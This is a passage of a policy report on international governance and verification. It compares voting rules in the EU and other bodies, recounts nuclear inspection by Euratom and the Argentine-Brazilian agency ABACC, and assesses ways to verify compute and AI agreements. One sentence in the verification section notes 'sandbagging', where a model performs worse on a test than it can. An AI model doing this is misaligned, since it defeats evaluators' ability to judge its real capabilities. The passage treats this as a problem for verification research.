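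The Wassenaar Arrangement's 42 members, which span several continents rather than one region, agree by consensus on lists of weapons and dual-use goods whose export each will control. China is not a member, but Russia is, and after 2022 it blocked many additions to the lists. Existing controls stayed in force and technical meetings continued, but governments that wanted new controls began to introduce them on their own. In September 2024 the United States restricted exports of quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking equipment, and waived some licensing requirements for exports to countries with equivalent rules. In 2025 the EU added items to its own list that members of Wassenaar and similar groups had discussed but could not adopt. Companies now have to check several national lists, and buyers have a reason to turn to countries without equivalent rules.

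### Accepting defeat in the EU

EU governments adopted the AI Act by qualified majority. In the Council, where ministers from the member states vote, a law needs the support of 55% of members, or 15 of 27, representing at least 65% of the population. Blocking it takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the population. The directly elected Parliament must also agree. Normally only the European Commission can propose a law, so a hostile member can't prevent a proposal.

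The EU's qualified majority rule affected the bargaining over the AI Act, even though national ambassadors approved the final text unanimously in February 2024. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy had opposed strict binding rules for the most general AI models. They have about 47% of the EU's population but were one government short of a blocking minority. The compromise kept binding duties and reserved the heaviest for models that pose systemic risk. If the decision had required consensus, any one of the three could have held out for voluntary codes.

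The Commission's AI Office, not any national government, controls day-to-day enforcement against developers of general-purpose models. The AI Board, with one representative from each member state, coordinates national regulators and gives advice. It adopts its rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority and cannot veto an investigation. A government that wanted to protect a national company would have to persuade the Commission or support the company in court. It could still block the EU's seven-year budget, which needs unanimity.

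Besides sharing a market and a court, EU states vote together on hundreds of other matters, which makes it easier to accept being outvoted on one. A government that loses on AI this year may win on fisheries or farm subsidies next year. Governments have kept their vetoes over defence and most of foreign policy. Some, such as Ireland and Denmark, also negotiated exemptions from EU policing rules years before the AI Act, so they are not automatically bound by certain provisions of the Act on police use of biometric systems.

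Even in the EU, a majority can outvote members and still not get its policy carried out. In September 2015 the Council outvoted Czechia, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia on a scheme to relocate asylum seekers. Hungary and Slovakia sued and lost. But the EU relocated only about 35,000 people of a planned 160,000, and in 2020 its court found that Czechia, Hungary and Poland had broken their obligations. All of them stayed in the EU, evidently because they valued membership more than they disliked the ruling.

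### Weighted votes

Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, of the research group Forethought, have suggested the satellite organisation Intelsat as a model for an international project to build advanced AI. Intelsat began in 1964 as a venture open to countries worldwide. Members' votes depended on their investment, which gave the United States about 61% at the start. Under permanent rules that took effect in 1973, each member's share was based on its use of the satellites, and no member could normally cast more than 40% of the votes.

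A leading AI power has little reason to share its technology with a body where small states can outvote it. Linking votes to contributions gives that power a reason to join and lets others gain influence as they invest more. But rivals may reject the terms. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat for most of the Cold War, and in 1971 it founded Intersputnik with its allies, where each member had one vote. If the United States led an AI project, it could expect a similar response from China.

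A small member's share of the votes can also overstate its influence. Suppose that A, B, C and D have 45, 25, 20 and 10 votes, and a decision needs 60. A can pass anything with the support of B or C, and nothing can pass without A, because the other three have only 55 votes together. D has a tenth of the votes but can never change a result. If the threshold were 67, A would still have a veto, but D would matter because A and C would need its votes whenever B was opposed.

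Weighted voting suits a region where no member dominates. Germany, the EU's largest member, has about 19% of the EU's population. India has almost three-quarters of South Asia's, so if votes were weighted by population, Pakistan's would hardly ever change the result. In the SCO, the result would depend on the measure used. China accounts for roughly 70% of members' combined economic output, but India has slightly more people. Each has over 40% of the members' population, so either could block a decision that required the support of states representing 65% of it. But if the SCO also adopted the EU's rule that at least four states must oppose a decision to block it, India would need three allies.

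The SCO has already run into this problem over its planned development bank. *SCO At 25* (Singh, 2026) reports that China wants capital shares weighted as in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which would favour the largest economy, while Russia and India prefer a different arrangement. China has about 26% of the votes in the AIIB, enough to block major decisions, which need 75%. A shared computing centre would raise the same question if members contributed unequal amounts, and the SCO's concept for data centres will probably raise it eventually.

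### Opt-outs and smaller groups

An opt-out lets a body adopt a rule over one member's objection without forcing that member to comply. The International Whaling Commission, a worldwide organisation, voted for a ban on commercial whaling in 1982. Norway lodged a formal objection, so the ban doesn't bind it, and it has remained a member while hunting whales. Opt-outs are tolerable when one country's refusal does limited damage, so they might work for AI labelling rules. They would do little for a ban on AI tools that attack power grids, because the state most likely to opt out is the one its neighbours fear.

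Smaller groups have a different weakness, which is that other members may object when they ask to use common resources. EU law lets nine or more members go ahead with "enhanced cooperation" as a last resort, if the Council authorises it by qualified majority. In 2011 the Council allowed 25 members to create a single patent without Spain and Italy. Both countries sued and lost in 2013, and Italy later joined. Under the SCO's Charter, members that stay out of a project cannot prevent it, but a government could still object if the group asked for office space or staff from the common budget. The testing centre's supporters would therefore do best to pay for it themselves.

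### Does consensus keep rivals in?

Supporters of consensus argue that it keeps rivals in an organisation but produces weak commitments, whereas majority rule gets more done but may drive out members that lose votes. The record only partly supports this. India and Pakistan have both stayed in the SCO, and Russia has stayed in the OSCE. India's veto has also kept it in SAARC, but that organisation's leaders don't meet.

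Consensus doesn't always produce weak commitments. Wassenaar's members used it for a quarter of a century to agree on long, technically precise control lists. The rule was the same in 2021 and 2023, but Russia's relations with the other members had changed. Similarly, majority voting doesn't fully explain the AI Act. The EU's governments already trusted each other when they chose that rule, so comparing the EU with the SCO can't separate the effect of voting from the effect of good relations.

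Members that lose a vote may leave. In September 2018 the Whaling Commission voted 41 to 27 against Japan's proposal to allow commercial whaling again, and Japan left the following June. Hungary was outvoted on asylum in the EU, but it had far more to lose by leaving. A new AI body would be closer to the Whaling Commission, because it would cover one subject and have few benefits to withhold from members that leave. Letting a majority impose inspections or limits on compute would therefore be unwise. Some scholars have proposed that the SCO take urgent decisions by majority and keep consensus for long-term questions, but rivals would then argue over what counts as urgent.

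Founders could instead keep consensus for new duties and make it harder to veto work that members have already approved. If members failed to agree on a budget, the previous one could continue automatically and rise with inflation. A director could stay in office until a successor was ready, or a deputy could take over. A fixed number of members could have the right to put an item on the agenda or request a technical inquiry, as under the Moscow Mechanism. India and Pakistan might accept such terms for a testing centre, since each would keep its veto over what the centre may test. They would have to agree to the terms at the founding, because either could block the change afterwards.

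## Nuclear inspection between neighbours in Europe and Latin America

Two regional bodies have inspected their members' nuclear plants for decades, though none can inspect its members' AI programmes. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) covers the 27 EU states. The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) covers two countries whose armed forces once drew up plans for war with each other. Latin America also has a treaty that bans nuclear weapons across the region but leaves most of the inspecting to others. All three arrangements work alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors apply safeguards, meaning the accounting, inspection and monitoring meant to reveal whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

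### Euratom's powers

Six countries, including France and West Germany, signed the Euratom treaty in 1957. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the Community owns the special fissile material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, that members and their companies produce or import. Holders may use and consume the material freely if they follow the treaty's rules on safeguards, supply and safety, so a German power company buys and burns its fuel much as if it owned it. Common ownership matters more when a company breaks the rules, because the treaty's harshest penalty is to take the material away.

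Operators have to describe each plant's technical layout to the European Commission, keep records of the nuclear material they hold and report changes, normally every month. Its inspectors may at any time enter any place that holds nuclear material, see the data and question the people who handle the material. A government can send an official along, but the official may not delay the visit. If an operator refuses entry, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's court for an order, and the president has three days to decide. The treaty exempts material that a member is processing for defence or has placed in a military establishment, so inspectors check France's civil plutonium but not its warheads.

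Most penalties fall on companies. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel manufacturer under outside administration for four months after it breached accounting rules. The Commission can also instruct governments. In 2004 it ordered Britain to produce a plan for an old storage pond at Sellafield whose contents inspectors could not properly check.

Most Euratom members also had to accept IAEA safeguards when they joined the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They did not want two sets of inspectors repeating each other's work, so they signed an agreement in 1973 that let Euratom keep its own system. The IAEA took account of Euratom's findings but reached its own conclusions. Inspectors from the two organisations now share some equipment and make many visits together.

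The division of labour between the IAEA and regional inspectors is still contentious. Marzo (2025), in *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, calculates that the Euratom countries, Argentina and Brazil account for about 37% of what the IAEA spends on safeguards, although regional inspectors already cover them. In 1999 a group of experts proposed ways for the IAEA to rely more on regional findings, but Marzo says its staff ignored the proposals. Marzo is ABACC's secretary and would like regional bodies to have a larger role. But the IAEA has a good reason to keep checking for itself, because a distant government may not believe a report that friendly neighbours have written about each other.

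### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Both regional systems depend on a simple calculation. Suppose a plant starts the year with a stock B, receives R, ships out S and measures a stock of E at the end. The material unaccounted for is

M = B + R − S − E

A plant that starts with 500 kg of uranium, receives 300 kg, ships 290 kg and ends with 505 kg has 5 kg unaccounted for. Someone may have taken it, or the measurements may be slightly off. Let M be the amount unaccounted for and σ its standard error. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they raise the alarm when M exceeds 1.645σ. They then have at least a 95% chance of detecting a diversion only if it is at least 2 × 1.645σ, or about 3.29σ.

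The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make a bomb. Detecting the loss of 8 kg with these error rates requires a σ below 8/3.29, or about 2.4 kg. A large plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used fuel, with a measurement error of 1%, has a σ of 80 kg. Inspectors who relied only on its annual accounts could miss the loss of enough plutonium for several bombs, so they also use seals, cameras, more frequent stocktaking and surprise visits.

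### The Latin American ban

Latin American governments began work on a regional ban on nuclear weapons after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and opened the Treaty of Tlatelolco for signature in February 1967. It forbids parties to test, use, make or possess the weapons, or to let anyone station them on their territory. The IAEA reproduces the text in *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America (Tlatelolco Treaty)*.

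The treaty's agency, OPANAL, is in Mexico City. It holds conferences, collects members' declarations of compliance, and consults governments when someone raises a doubt. It has no permanent inspectors. Each party makes a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and under amendments from 1992 only the IAEA can carry out special inspections of a suspected violation. OPANAL can therefore manage with a small staff, but it must rely on other organisations for evidence.

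The drafters disagreed about whether the treaty should bind anyone before everyone had joined. Under their compromise, it would take effect only once every state in the region had ratified it, outside powers had ratified two protocols, and safeguards agreements were in place. But any state could waive these conditions for itself and be bound immediately. NTI's *Treaty of Tlatelolco* (1967) therefore gives the date of entry into force only as "For each Government individually". By 1969 eleven states had used the waiver, enough to set up OPANAL.

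Brazil ratified the treaty in 1968 without using the waiver, and Argentina signed but did not ratify. The treaty bound neither country until 1994, although they had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes. Cuba, the last country to join, ratified in 2002.

The waiver let Mexico and others start work without giving a veto to the two states with the largest nuclear programmes, which could still join later. Most early members sacrificed little because they had no programme to give up. A state that feared a neighbour's bomb would find the waiver much harder to use, because it would be accepting a limit that the neighbour had not accepted.

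The protocols deal with states outside the region. Protocol I applies to Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States, which have territories in the zone and must keep them free of nuclear weapons. In Protocol II, the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises promise to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. All these states have ratified, but some attached declarations that keep certain options open, for instance if a member attacks them with a nuclear power's help. In November 2022 OPANAL's members asked those states to review or withdraw the declarations, according to NTI's *Tlatelolco Treaty*. Even so, Latin America has done better than Southeast Asia, whose leaders are still trying to get the nuclear powers to sign the protocol to their own region's treaty.

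### How Argentina and Brazil came to inspect each other

In the early 1980s Argentina and Brazil were each enriching uranium in secret. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 to a few per cent for most power reactors, or about 90% for a bomb. A country that can enrich uranium for reactors can usually learn to enrich it for bombs, so each programme worried observers abroad.

The most serious dispute between Brazil and Argentina was about water. Brazil was building the Itaipu dam with Paraguay on the Paraná River, and Argentina feared that it would ruin plans for another dam downstream. In 1974 Brazil's president, Ernesto Geisel, wrote on a memorandum that nuclear cooperation would have to wait until the two countries had settled such matters.

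Outsiders suggested inspections anyway. In 1974, West German officials, who were negotiating to sell Brazil eight reactors, proposed a South American version of Euratom. In 1977, US congressman Paul Findley proposed that Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's plants. *"A verification cotton" between crystals* (2025), which draws on archives in Argentina, Brazil and Germany, reports that Argentine officials liked Findley's idea but Brazilian officials dismissed it as one person's initiative.

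| Year | Step | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay settle the dam dispute | Military in both |
| 1980 | Agreement to cooperate on nuclear technology | Military in both |
| 1983 | Argentina tells Brazil about its enrichment plant before announcing it | Military in both |
| 1985 | Joint declaration on nuclear policy at Iguaçu | Civilian in both |
| 1987–88 | The presidents visit each other's enrichment plants | Civilian in both |
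| 1990 | Agreement on a common system of nuclear accounting | Civilian in both |
| 1991 | Treaty creating ABACC | Civilian in both |
| 1992 | First ABACC inspections | Civilian in both |

In May 1985 Argentina's new civilian government proposed a system of bilateral control. Brazil's president, José Sarney, improved relations but postponed a formal system because the armed forces resisted it. His successor, Fernando Collor, had more freedom, and in September 1990 he went to the Cachimbo military base in the Amazon and threw a symbolic spadeful of lime on a site intended for nuclear tests.

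The negotiators at first expected Argentina and Brazil to inspect each other's plants through their national nuclear commissions. They changed their minds because an anomaly that one country's officials found in the other could quickly become a quarrel between governments. A separate agency, which a Brazilian safeguards expert compared to cotton placed between two crystals, could look into the anomaly first as a technical matter.

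### ABACC's staff and inspections

Argentina and Brazil run ABACC as equals. Each appoints two of the four members of its governing commission and six of its twelve officers. The secretary and deputy secretary, one from each country, swap posts every year. The two governments also split the budget equally; *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) puts it at about $5 million a year. The agency has no laboratories of its own, so it sends samples to laboratories in the two countries.

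About 100 people serve as inspectors. They work in the two countries' nuclear sectors and join ABACC only for particular missions. Argentines inspect Brazilian plants, and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives these figures for the year:

| | Argentina | Brazil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 | 112 |
| of which unannounced | 2 | 15 | 17 |
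| Visits to check plant designs | 39 | 22 | 61 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 | 543 |

In 2025, ABACC carried out 119 inspections in Brazil and Argentina. Brazil had a third of the facilities but took up 71% of the inspectors' time, partly because a transfer of used fuel at the Angra 2 power station needed almost constant supervision from April to September. Inspectors made 1,581 measurements with portable equipment and applied 1,265 seals. They found no evidence that either country had broken its commitments.

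ABACC uses engineers from the industry as inspectors, and its planning directors told Dunlap that these inspectors know the technical details of the plants they visit, which IAEA inspectors may not. But this practice also puts a potential competitor's engineers inside the plant. The two governments may also overlook each other's lapses, since both want to keep foreign critics away.

A four-party agreement between Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA reduces that danger. The parties signed it in December 1991, and it took effect in March 1994. The IAEA inspects the same plants, often jointly with ABACC, but draws its own conclusions and can report a violation to the UN Security Council. ABACC's commission has two members from each country and could easily deadlock over a serious accusation, but neither government can stop the IAEA from investigating. IAEA staff doubted ABACC too. Marzo recalled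 in an interview that it took about three years to convince them that the new agency could do proper technical work.

ABACC covers all nuclear material in Argentina and Brazil, including the Brazilian navy's. Its mandate is wider than Euratom's, and much wider than the civilian mandates that regional bodies have for AI. Brazil's plan for a nuclear-powered submarine will test this arrangement, because inspectors cannot easily check fuel in a vessel at sea. The four-party agreement allows special procedures for such fuel, and Brazil began discussing them with the IAEA in December 2021, according to IAEA (2024).

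### The screened centrifuges at Resende

In 2004 Brazil was preparing to start an enrichment plant at Resende. The plant uses centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the lighter uranium isotope from the heavier one. Brazil accepted inspections but put screens around the machines, arguing that visitors might steal the design. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor, 2015) describes the negotiations with the IAEA as hard.

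Inspectors could measure the uranium entering and leaving the hall without seeing the centrifuges, but they could not rule out a hidden pipe feeding in undeclared uranium, or a change in the connections that would let the plant produce material for a bomb. The plant's declared accounts might balance in either case.

The two sides announced an agreement in principle that November. Brazil kept the centrifuges covered but let inspectors see the surrounding pipes, valves and connections. The compromise worked because inspectors needed to know where the uranium went, and could find out without learning how the centrifuges were built. A government worried about commercial secrets in AI might look for a similar way to limit what inspectors see, though this would be harder if the evidence of a violation were in the secret design itself.

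The settlement did not end Brazil's resistance to wider inspections. Since 1997 the IAEA has asked states to accept an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more power to look for undeclared sites. Spektor reports that both countries had refused it. Some Argentines feared that the protocol would make ABACC redundant and end their only means of looking into Brazil's programme. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate controls on nuclear exports, accepted the four-party agreement as a provisional substitute for the protocol when a country buys enrichment technology.

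Careful accounting at declared plants does not rule out secret ones. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002, as Wasil and colleagues recount, and IAEA inspectors confirmed the violations only after that.

### Did inspection create trust?

Most of the reconciliation between Argentina and Brazil took place in the thirteen years between the dam settlement and the first ABACC inspection, so the dates do not support the idea that inspection turned them from rivals into partners. The two governments give the same order of events. In a letter titled *Request for the inclusion of a supplementary item in the agenda*, their ambassadors to the UN, Tropepi and Danese (2025), say that ABACC followed a long process of building confidence.

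Democratisation cannot explain the start of this process either, because generals governed both countries when it began. It probably mattered more for the last step, formal inspections, which required opening sites that the Brazilian armed forces controlled. Collor could overrule the military in a way that Sarney could not.

Researchers also disagree about how much Argentina and Brazil feared each other's nuclear programmes. Spektor describes one group who think that each country developed nuclear technology as insurance against the other, until Argentina, weakened by economic crisis and defeat in the 1982 Falklands War, sought an accommodation. Another group think that neither country feared the other's programme very much, and that resentment of American pressure brought them together. Spektor's documents and interviews mostly support the second view. Argentina knew about the Cachimbo site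 while Brazil was still denying it, but continued the talks. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) went further and concluded that the political rivalry had never become a nuclear one.

This evidence is imperfect because few Brazilian documents are available and retired negotiators may remember themselves as calmer than they were. American intelligence took the danger more seriously at the time. Americas Quarterly's *The Long View* (2015) quotes a 1982 estimate that a nuclear device in one country would upset security relationships across the region.

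The presidents' visits to each other's enrichment plants make it harder to say whether trust or inspection should come first. Nobody measured anything, so the visits were not inspections, but they opened secret sites to a rival. Nicholas Wheeler, one of the historians who interviewed the negotiators, argues that such meetings built personal trust between the leaders, according to the Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*. Each step revealed a little more than the one before, so either government could stop if the other did not respond.

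Both governments also had reasons to accept inspection that had little to do with trusting each other. They were short of money, the US Congress had debated sanctions against them, and they regarded the NPT as unfair. Inspecting each other let them reassure foreign governments without joining the treaty, though Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

Inspection may have done more to preserve trust than to create it. In 2004 a Brazilian minister said the country should acquire the knowledge to build a bomb, and lost the job over it. Argentine officials worried about Brazil's intentions in those years. But according to a leaked American cable from 2009, they said that if Brazil left ABACC or developed a weapons capacity, Argentina would respond with an advanced peaceful project, such as a nuclear-powered icebreaker. Spektor concludes that the shared institutions have managed mutual suspicion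 without removing it. Nobody can say how the two countries would have reacted without ABACC, because no similar pair went without inspections.

### Why the Middle East and South Asia have no equivalent

Iran and Egypt proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East in 1974. In 2025, 171 states voted for the idea in a UN committee, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). But most experts believe that Israel has nuclear weapons, and it has not joined the NPT. Israel wants peace and recognition from its neighbours before it discusses a zone, while Arab governments want it to give up its weapons as part of making peace.

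A waiver like the one in Latin America would not help much in the Middle East. Egypt and Jordan could bind themselves early, but they have already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, and the dispute is mainly about Israel and Iran. War has also made inspection harder. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran restricted the IAEA's access. A state that expects another attack has a reason to hide what survived.

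Pakistan proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in South Asia in 1974, after India's first nuclear test, and offered mutual inspections in 1979. India refused both, largely because neither would have limited China. Both countries tested weapons in 1998, so a zone would now require them to disarm.

Dunlap thinks an agency like ABACC might be more feasible between India and Pakistan than in the Middle East, because both have nuclear weapons and have lived with each other's for decades. That seems too hopeful. The two countries may have avoided nuclear war out of caution without trusting each other, and they exchanged missile strikes in 2025. ABACC also checks that no nuclear material goes into weapons, whereas inspectors in South Asia would have to measure how much does, inside the programmes that each army most wants to hide.

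### Which features need countable material

The accounting equation works because a plant has less plutonium after someone takes some. A thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. The threshold for plutonium can be fixed because a bomb needs roughly the same amount as it did in 1957, but the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls as methods improve. Euratom's power to take material back would be of little use if the holder of a model could keep a copy.

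AI chips are physical objects, so a regional body could count them, seal them and compare purchases with stocks. The count would not show what the chips were computing, so inspectors would have to establish that by other means.

Random checks need a complete list of items but not a material balance. Suppose 10 of 1,000 declared items do not match their descriptions. If inspectors choose 260 items at random, the chance that they miss all ten is about 0.74¹⁰, or 5%. The calculation is the same for fuel containers and computer servers, and it fails if the host leaves a whole site off the list.

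Two rivals could adopt ABACC's institutional features for AI, because these do not depend on nuclear material. They could split the budget, staff an agency equally and inspect each other's computing centres. They could also give a worldwide body the right to check their findings, or let willing neighbours begin before the rest joined. A separate agency between the two governments might be even more useful for AI, because the results of a model test would be easier to dispute than a missing kilogram of uranium.

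## Checking how computing power and AI models are used in a region

Before neighbouring governments can check each other's AI programmes, they have to make promises specific enough for an inspector to tell whether they have been broken. "Responsible development" is too vague. A government could instead promise to tell the others where its large data centres are, to report or limit training runs above a certain size, to let someone test its models before release, or to keep AI out of particular uses, such as choosing military targets. These promises get harder to check in roughly that order. An inspector can recognise a large data centre by its heavy power line and cooling equipment, but a program that picks out targets can run on the same computers as one that counts trucks.

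Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assessed how far states could verify different kinds of agreement. Partners who pool resources in a project can already check it, because they see what happens to the money and machines. In 2025, states could not verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but the researchers thought five years of serious effort could change that. They expected only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even then.

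*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared computing is what its owner says it is, and that nobody is running a large undeclared operation elsewhere.

### The methods and how ready they are

| Method | What inspectors need | What they learn | Readiness in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
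| Declarations | Owners' lists of sites, chips and training runs | A register to check against | Ready | Owners can leave things out |
| Chip and power records | Sales, customs and electricity data | Roughly how many chips a country has, and who owns them | Ready if suppliers and utilities help | Smuggled chips; other industries with similar power use |
| Remote sensing | Satellite or aerial images | Location and rough capacity of large sites | Ready above about 10 megawatts | Misses small or hidden sites |
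| Site visits | Right of entry, serial numbers, trained staff | Whether the declared chips are there and working | Ready | Few inspectors; staged equipment |
| Location checks by chip | A software update and a network of servers | Which area a chip is in | About a year away | Works only when the chip is online |
| Metering on the chip | New hardware | How much computing the chip has done | Several years away | No working prototype |
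| Model evaluation | Access to the model, skilled testers | What the model can do | Ready for some risks | A model can do worse in a test than in use |

Declarations cost little, and inspectors need them to compare with what they find. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 mechanisms and found that the EU's rules, Britain's voluntary scheme and a US order revoked in 2025 all relied on figures that developers reported themselves. Outsiders often cannot check those figures. The research group Epoch AI, in *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, found that several developers had disclosed too little for anyone to estimate their training compute directly.

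A developer can work out the size of a training run as

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the chip's rated speed and U the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. The choice of U leaves a lot of room. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a language model, puts the training of its larger version at 4.6 × 10²³ operations, using values of U measured on a smaller one. A flat assumption of 30% would have given less than half as much. An inspector can avoid the argument by setting U to 1, because the chip-hours alone then show that the run cannot have exceeded 7.1 × 10²³ operations. That is far below the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

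Sales and customs records provide a second way to count chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the others but would leave about a million unaccounted for. A regional secretariat could compare its members' declarations with the open database of chip imports in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

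Broken chips make it harder to count a country's working chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a country with 100,000 chips would scrap about 450 a year, and unless inspectors saw them, its neighbours would have to trust its claim that they no longer worked.

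Electricity records help if the utilities cooperate. Researchers often measure computing capacity in units of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts day and night. Some smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw a similar amount, so power monitoring could raise false alarms. Ansari found no published study of how often this would happen.

Satellites can look for data centres without anyone's permission, and the best clue is cooling equipment that looks too big for the building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. They warn that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis, so intelligence agencies may do better. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping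 container. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that a government might also make a site harder to find by building it underground, pumping its heat into a lake or the sea, or putting the computers inside a power station.

*Huawei Horinger* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of 81,000 H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*, analysts could tell that one building was operating partly from the blur of moving fans on its cooling towers. But the capacity estimate also draws on company disclosures and on which chips Huawei could get, and TechSpot reports that estimates based on cooling equipment can vary by a factor of two depending on fan speed. Such estimates could show a neighbouring country that a large site exists, but would not be precise enough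 to prove that the site had exceeded a capacity limit by 30%.

Site visits give much better evidence, though a determined host can fool an inspector. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the indictment, dummy servers with the right labels and serial numbers replaced machines already sent to China, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors should therefore check that machines work, and ideally verify the chips' identity with a cryptographic key. Video tours cost less, but a host could replace the live picture with an AI-generated one, so the inspector has to keep making requests that the host could not have prepared for, such as opening a particular rack.

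Chips can also show where they are. A server at a known place sends a message that only one chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 2 milliseconds must be within

300,000 km/s × 0.002 s / 2 = 300 km

of the server. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of a server network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and Nvidia is developing the technology. It suits large countries better than small neighbours, because a circle of 300 km around Singapore takes in parts of Malaysia and Indonesia.

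Measuring what a chip does is harder, because the operation counters already in H100s were designed for debugging and an owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough to be useful.

Inspectors could also replay part of a training run. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with a record of the data used in between. An inspector picks one interval at random, repeats the training from the earlier copy and checks whether the result matches the later copy. The method needs a computer that both sides trust, and researchers have not yet developed provably secure versions.

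Evaluators can already test models for some dangerous skills, such as finding security flaws, but a test measures only what testers can get a model to do. Harack and colleagues list "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a test than it could, as an open problem. Developers also update models often, so someone has to check that the version in use is the one that passed.

Baker and colleagues add interviews, whistleblower protection and national intelligence, none of which needs much new technology. How well interviews and whistleblower protection work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Intelligence is awkward to use in a regional body because a government that shows its evidence to a rival may reveal its sources and methods.

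### A training run and a sample of sites

Suppose that members of a regional body must report every training run above 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its rated speed, and 4 × 10¹⁴ is a reasonable figure for useful work. The run then needs

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. That is 289 days on 10,000 chips or 29 days on 100,000. If inspectors visited the site once a year on a random day, they would have a 79% chance of arriving during the slower run and an 8% chance of arriving during the faster one. A yearly visit is therefore of limited use against the largest sites unless inspectors can also read records of past activity.

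Now suppose that members have declared 40 sites, that 2 of them break the rules, and that inspectors can visit 10, which they choose at random. The probability that they miss both is

(30 × 29) / (40 × 39) ≈ 0.56

so they find at least one with a probability of about 44%. They would need 27 visits to raise that to 90%.

If both sites belong to one state, a 44% chance of detection would deter it in the simplest version of the game between A and B, which requires 25%, but not in the version with costly inspections, which requires 50%. The 44% also assumes that inspectors recognise a violation whenever they visit the right site. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance of detection falls to 24%, slightly too low even for the simplest version.

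Other evidence can make up for a shortage of inspectors. If power records and satellite images narrowed the search to 15 suspicious sites that included both offenders, 10 visits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. Without that evidence, inspectors would need to visit 27 sites chosen at random to have the same chance. These methods don't help with undeclared sites.

### Newer chips and cheaper training

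The H100 is already an old chip. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that it accounted for less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026. A newer chip, the B200, has a rated speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it also does useful work at 40% of that speed, the same run takes 1.3 million chip-days, or 129 days on 10,000 chips and 13 days on 100,000. If an agreement limited the number of chips but not their speed, upgrading from the H100 to the B200 would more than double the computing power it allowed.

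Better training methods matter more. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁶/gᵗ in t years. Estimates of g vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives about 3, but bases this on the price of running models, not training them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt to the development of superintelligence, gives 60. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

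If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, it drops from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations in just over two years. At a factor of 10 this takes one year, and at 60 about seven months. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs 1,000 B200 chips for 129 days, and a site of that size is much smaller than those satellites reliably find. Small operators may gain less than the average rates suggest, though, since Epoch AI argues that some improvements save far more compute in large runs than in small ones.

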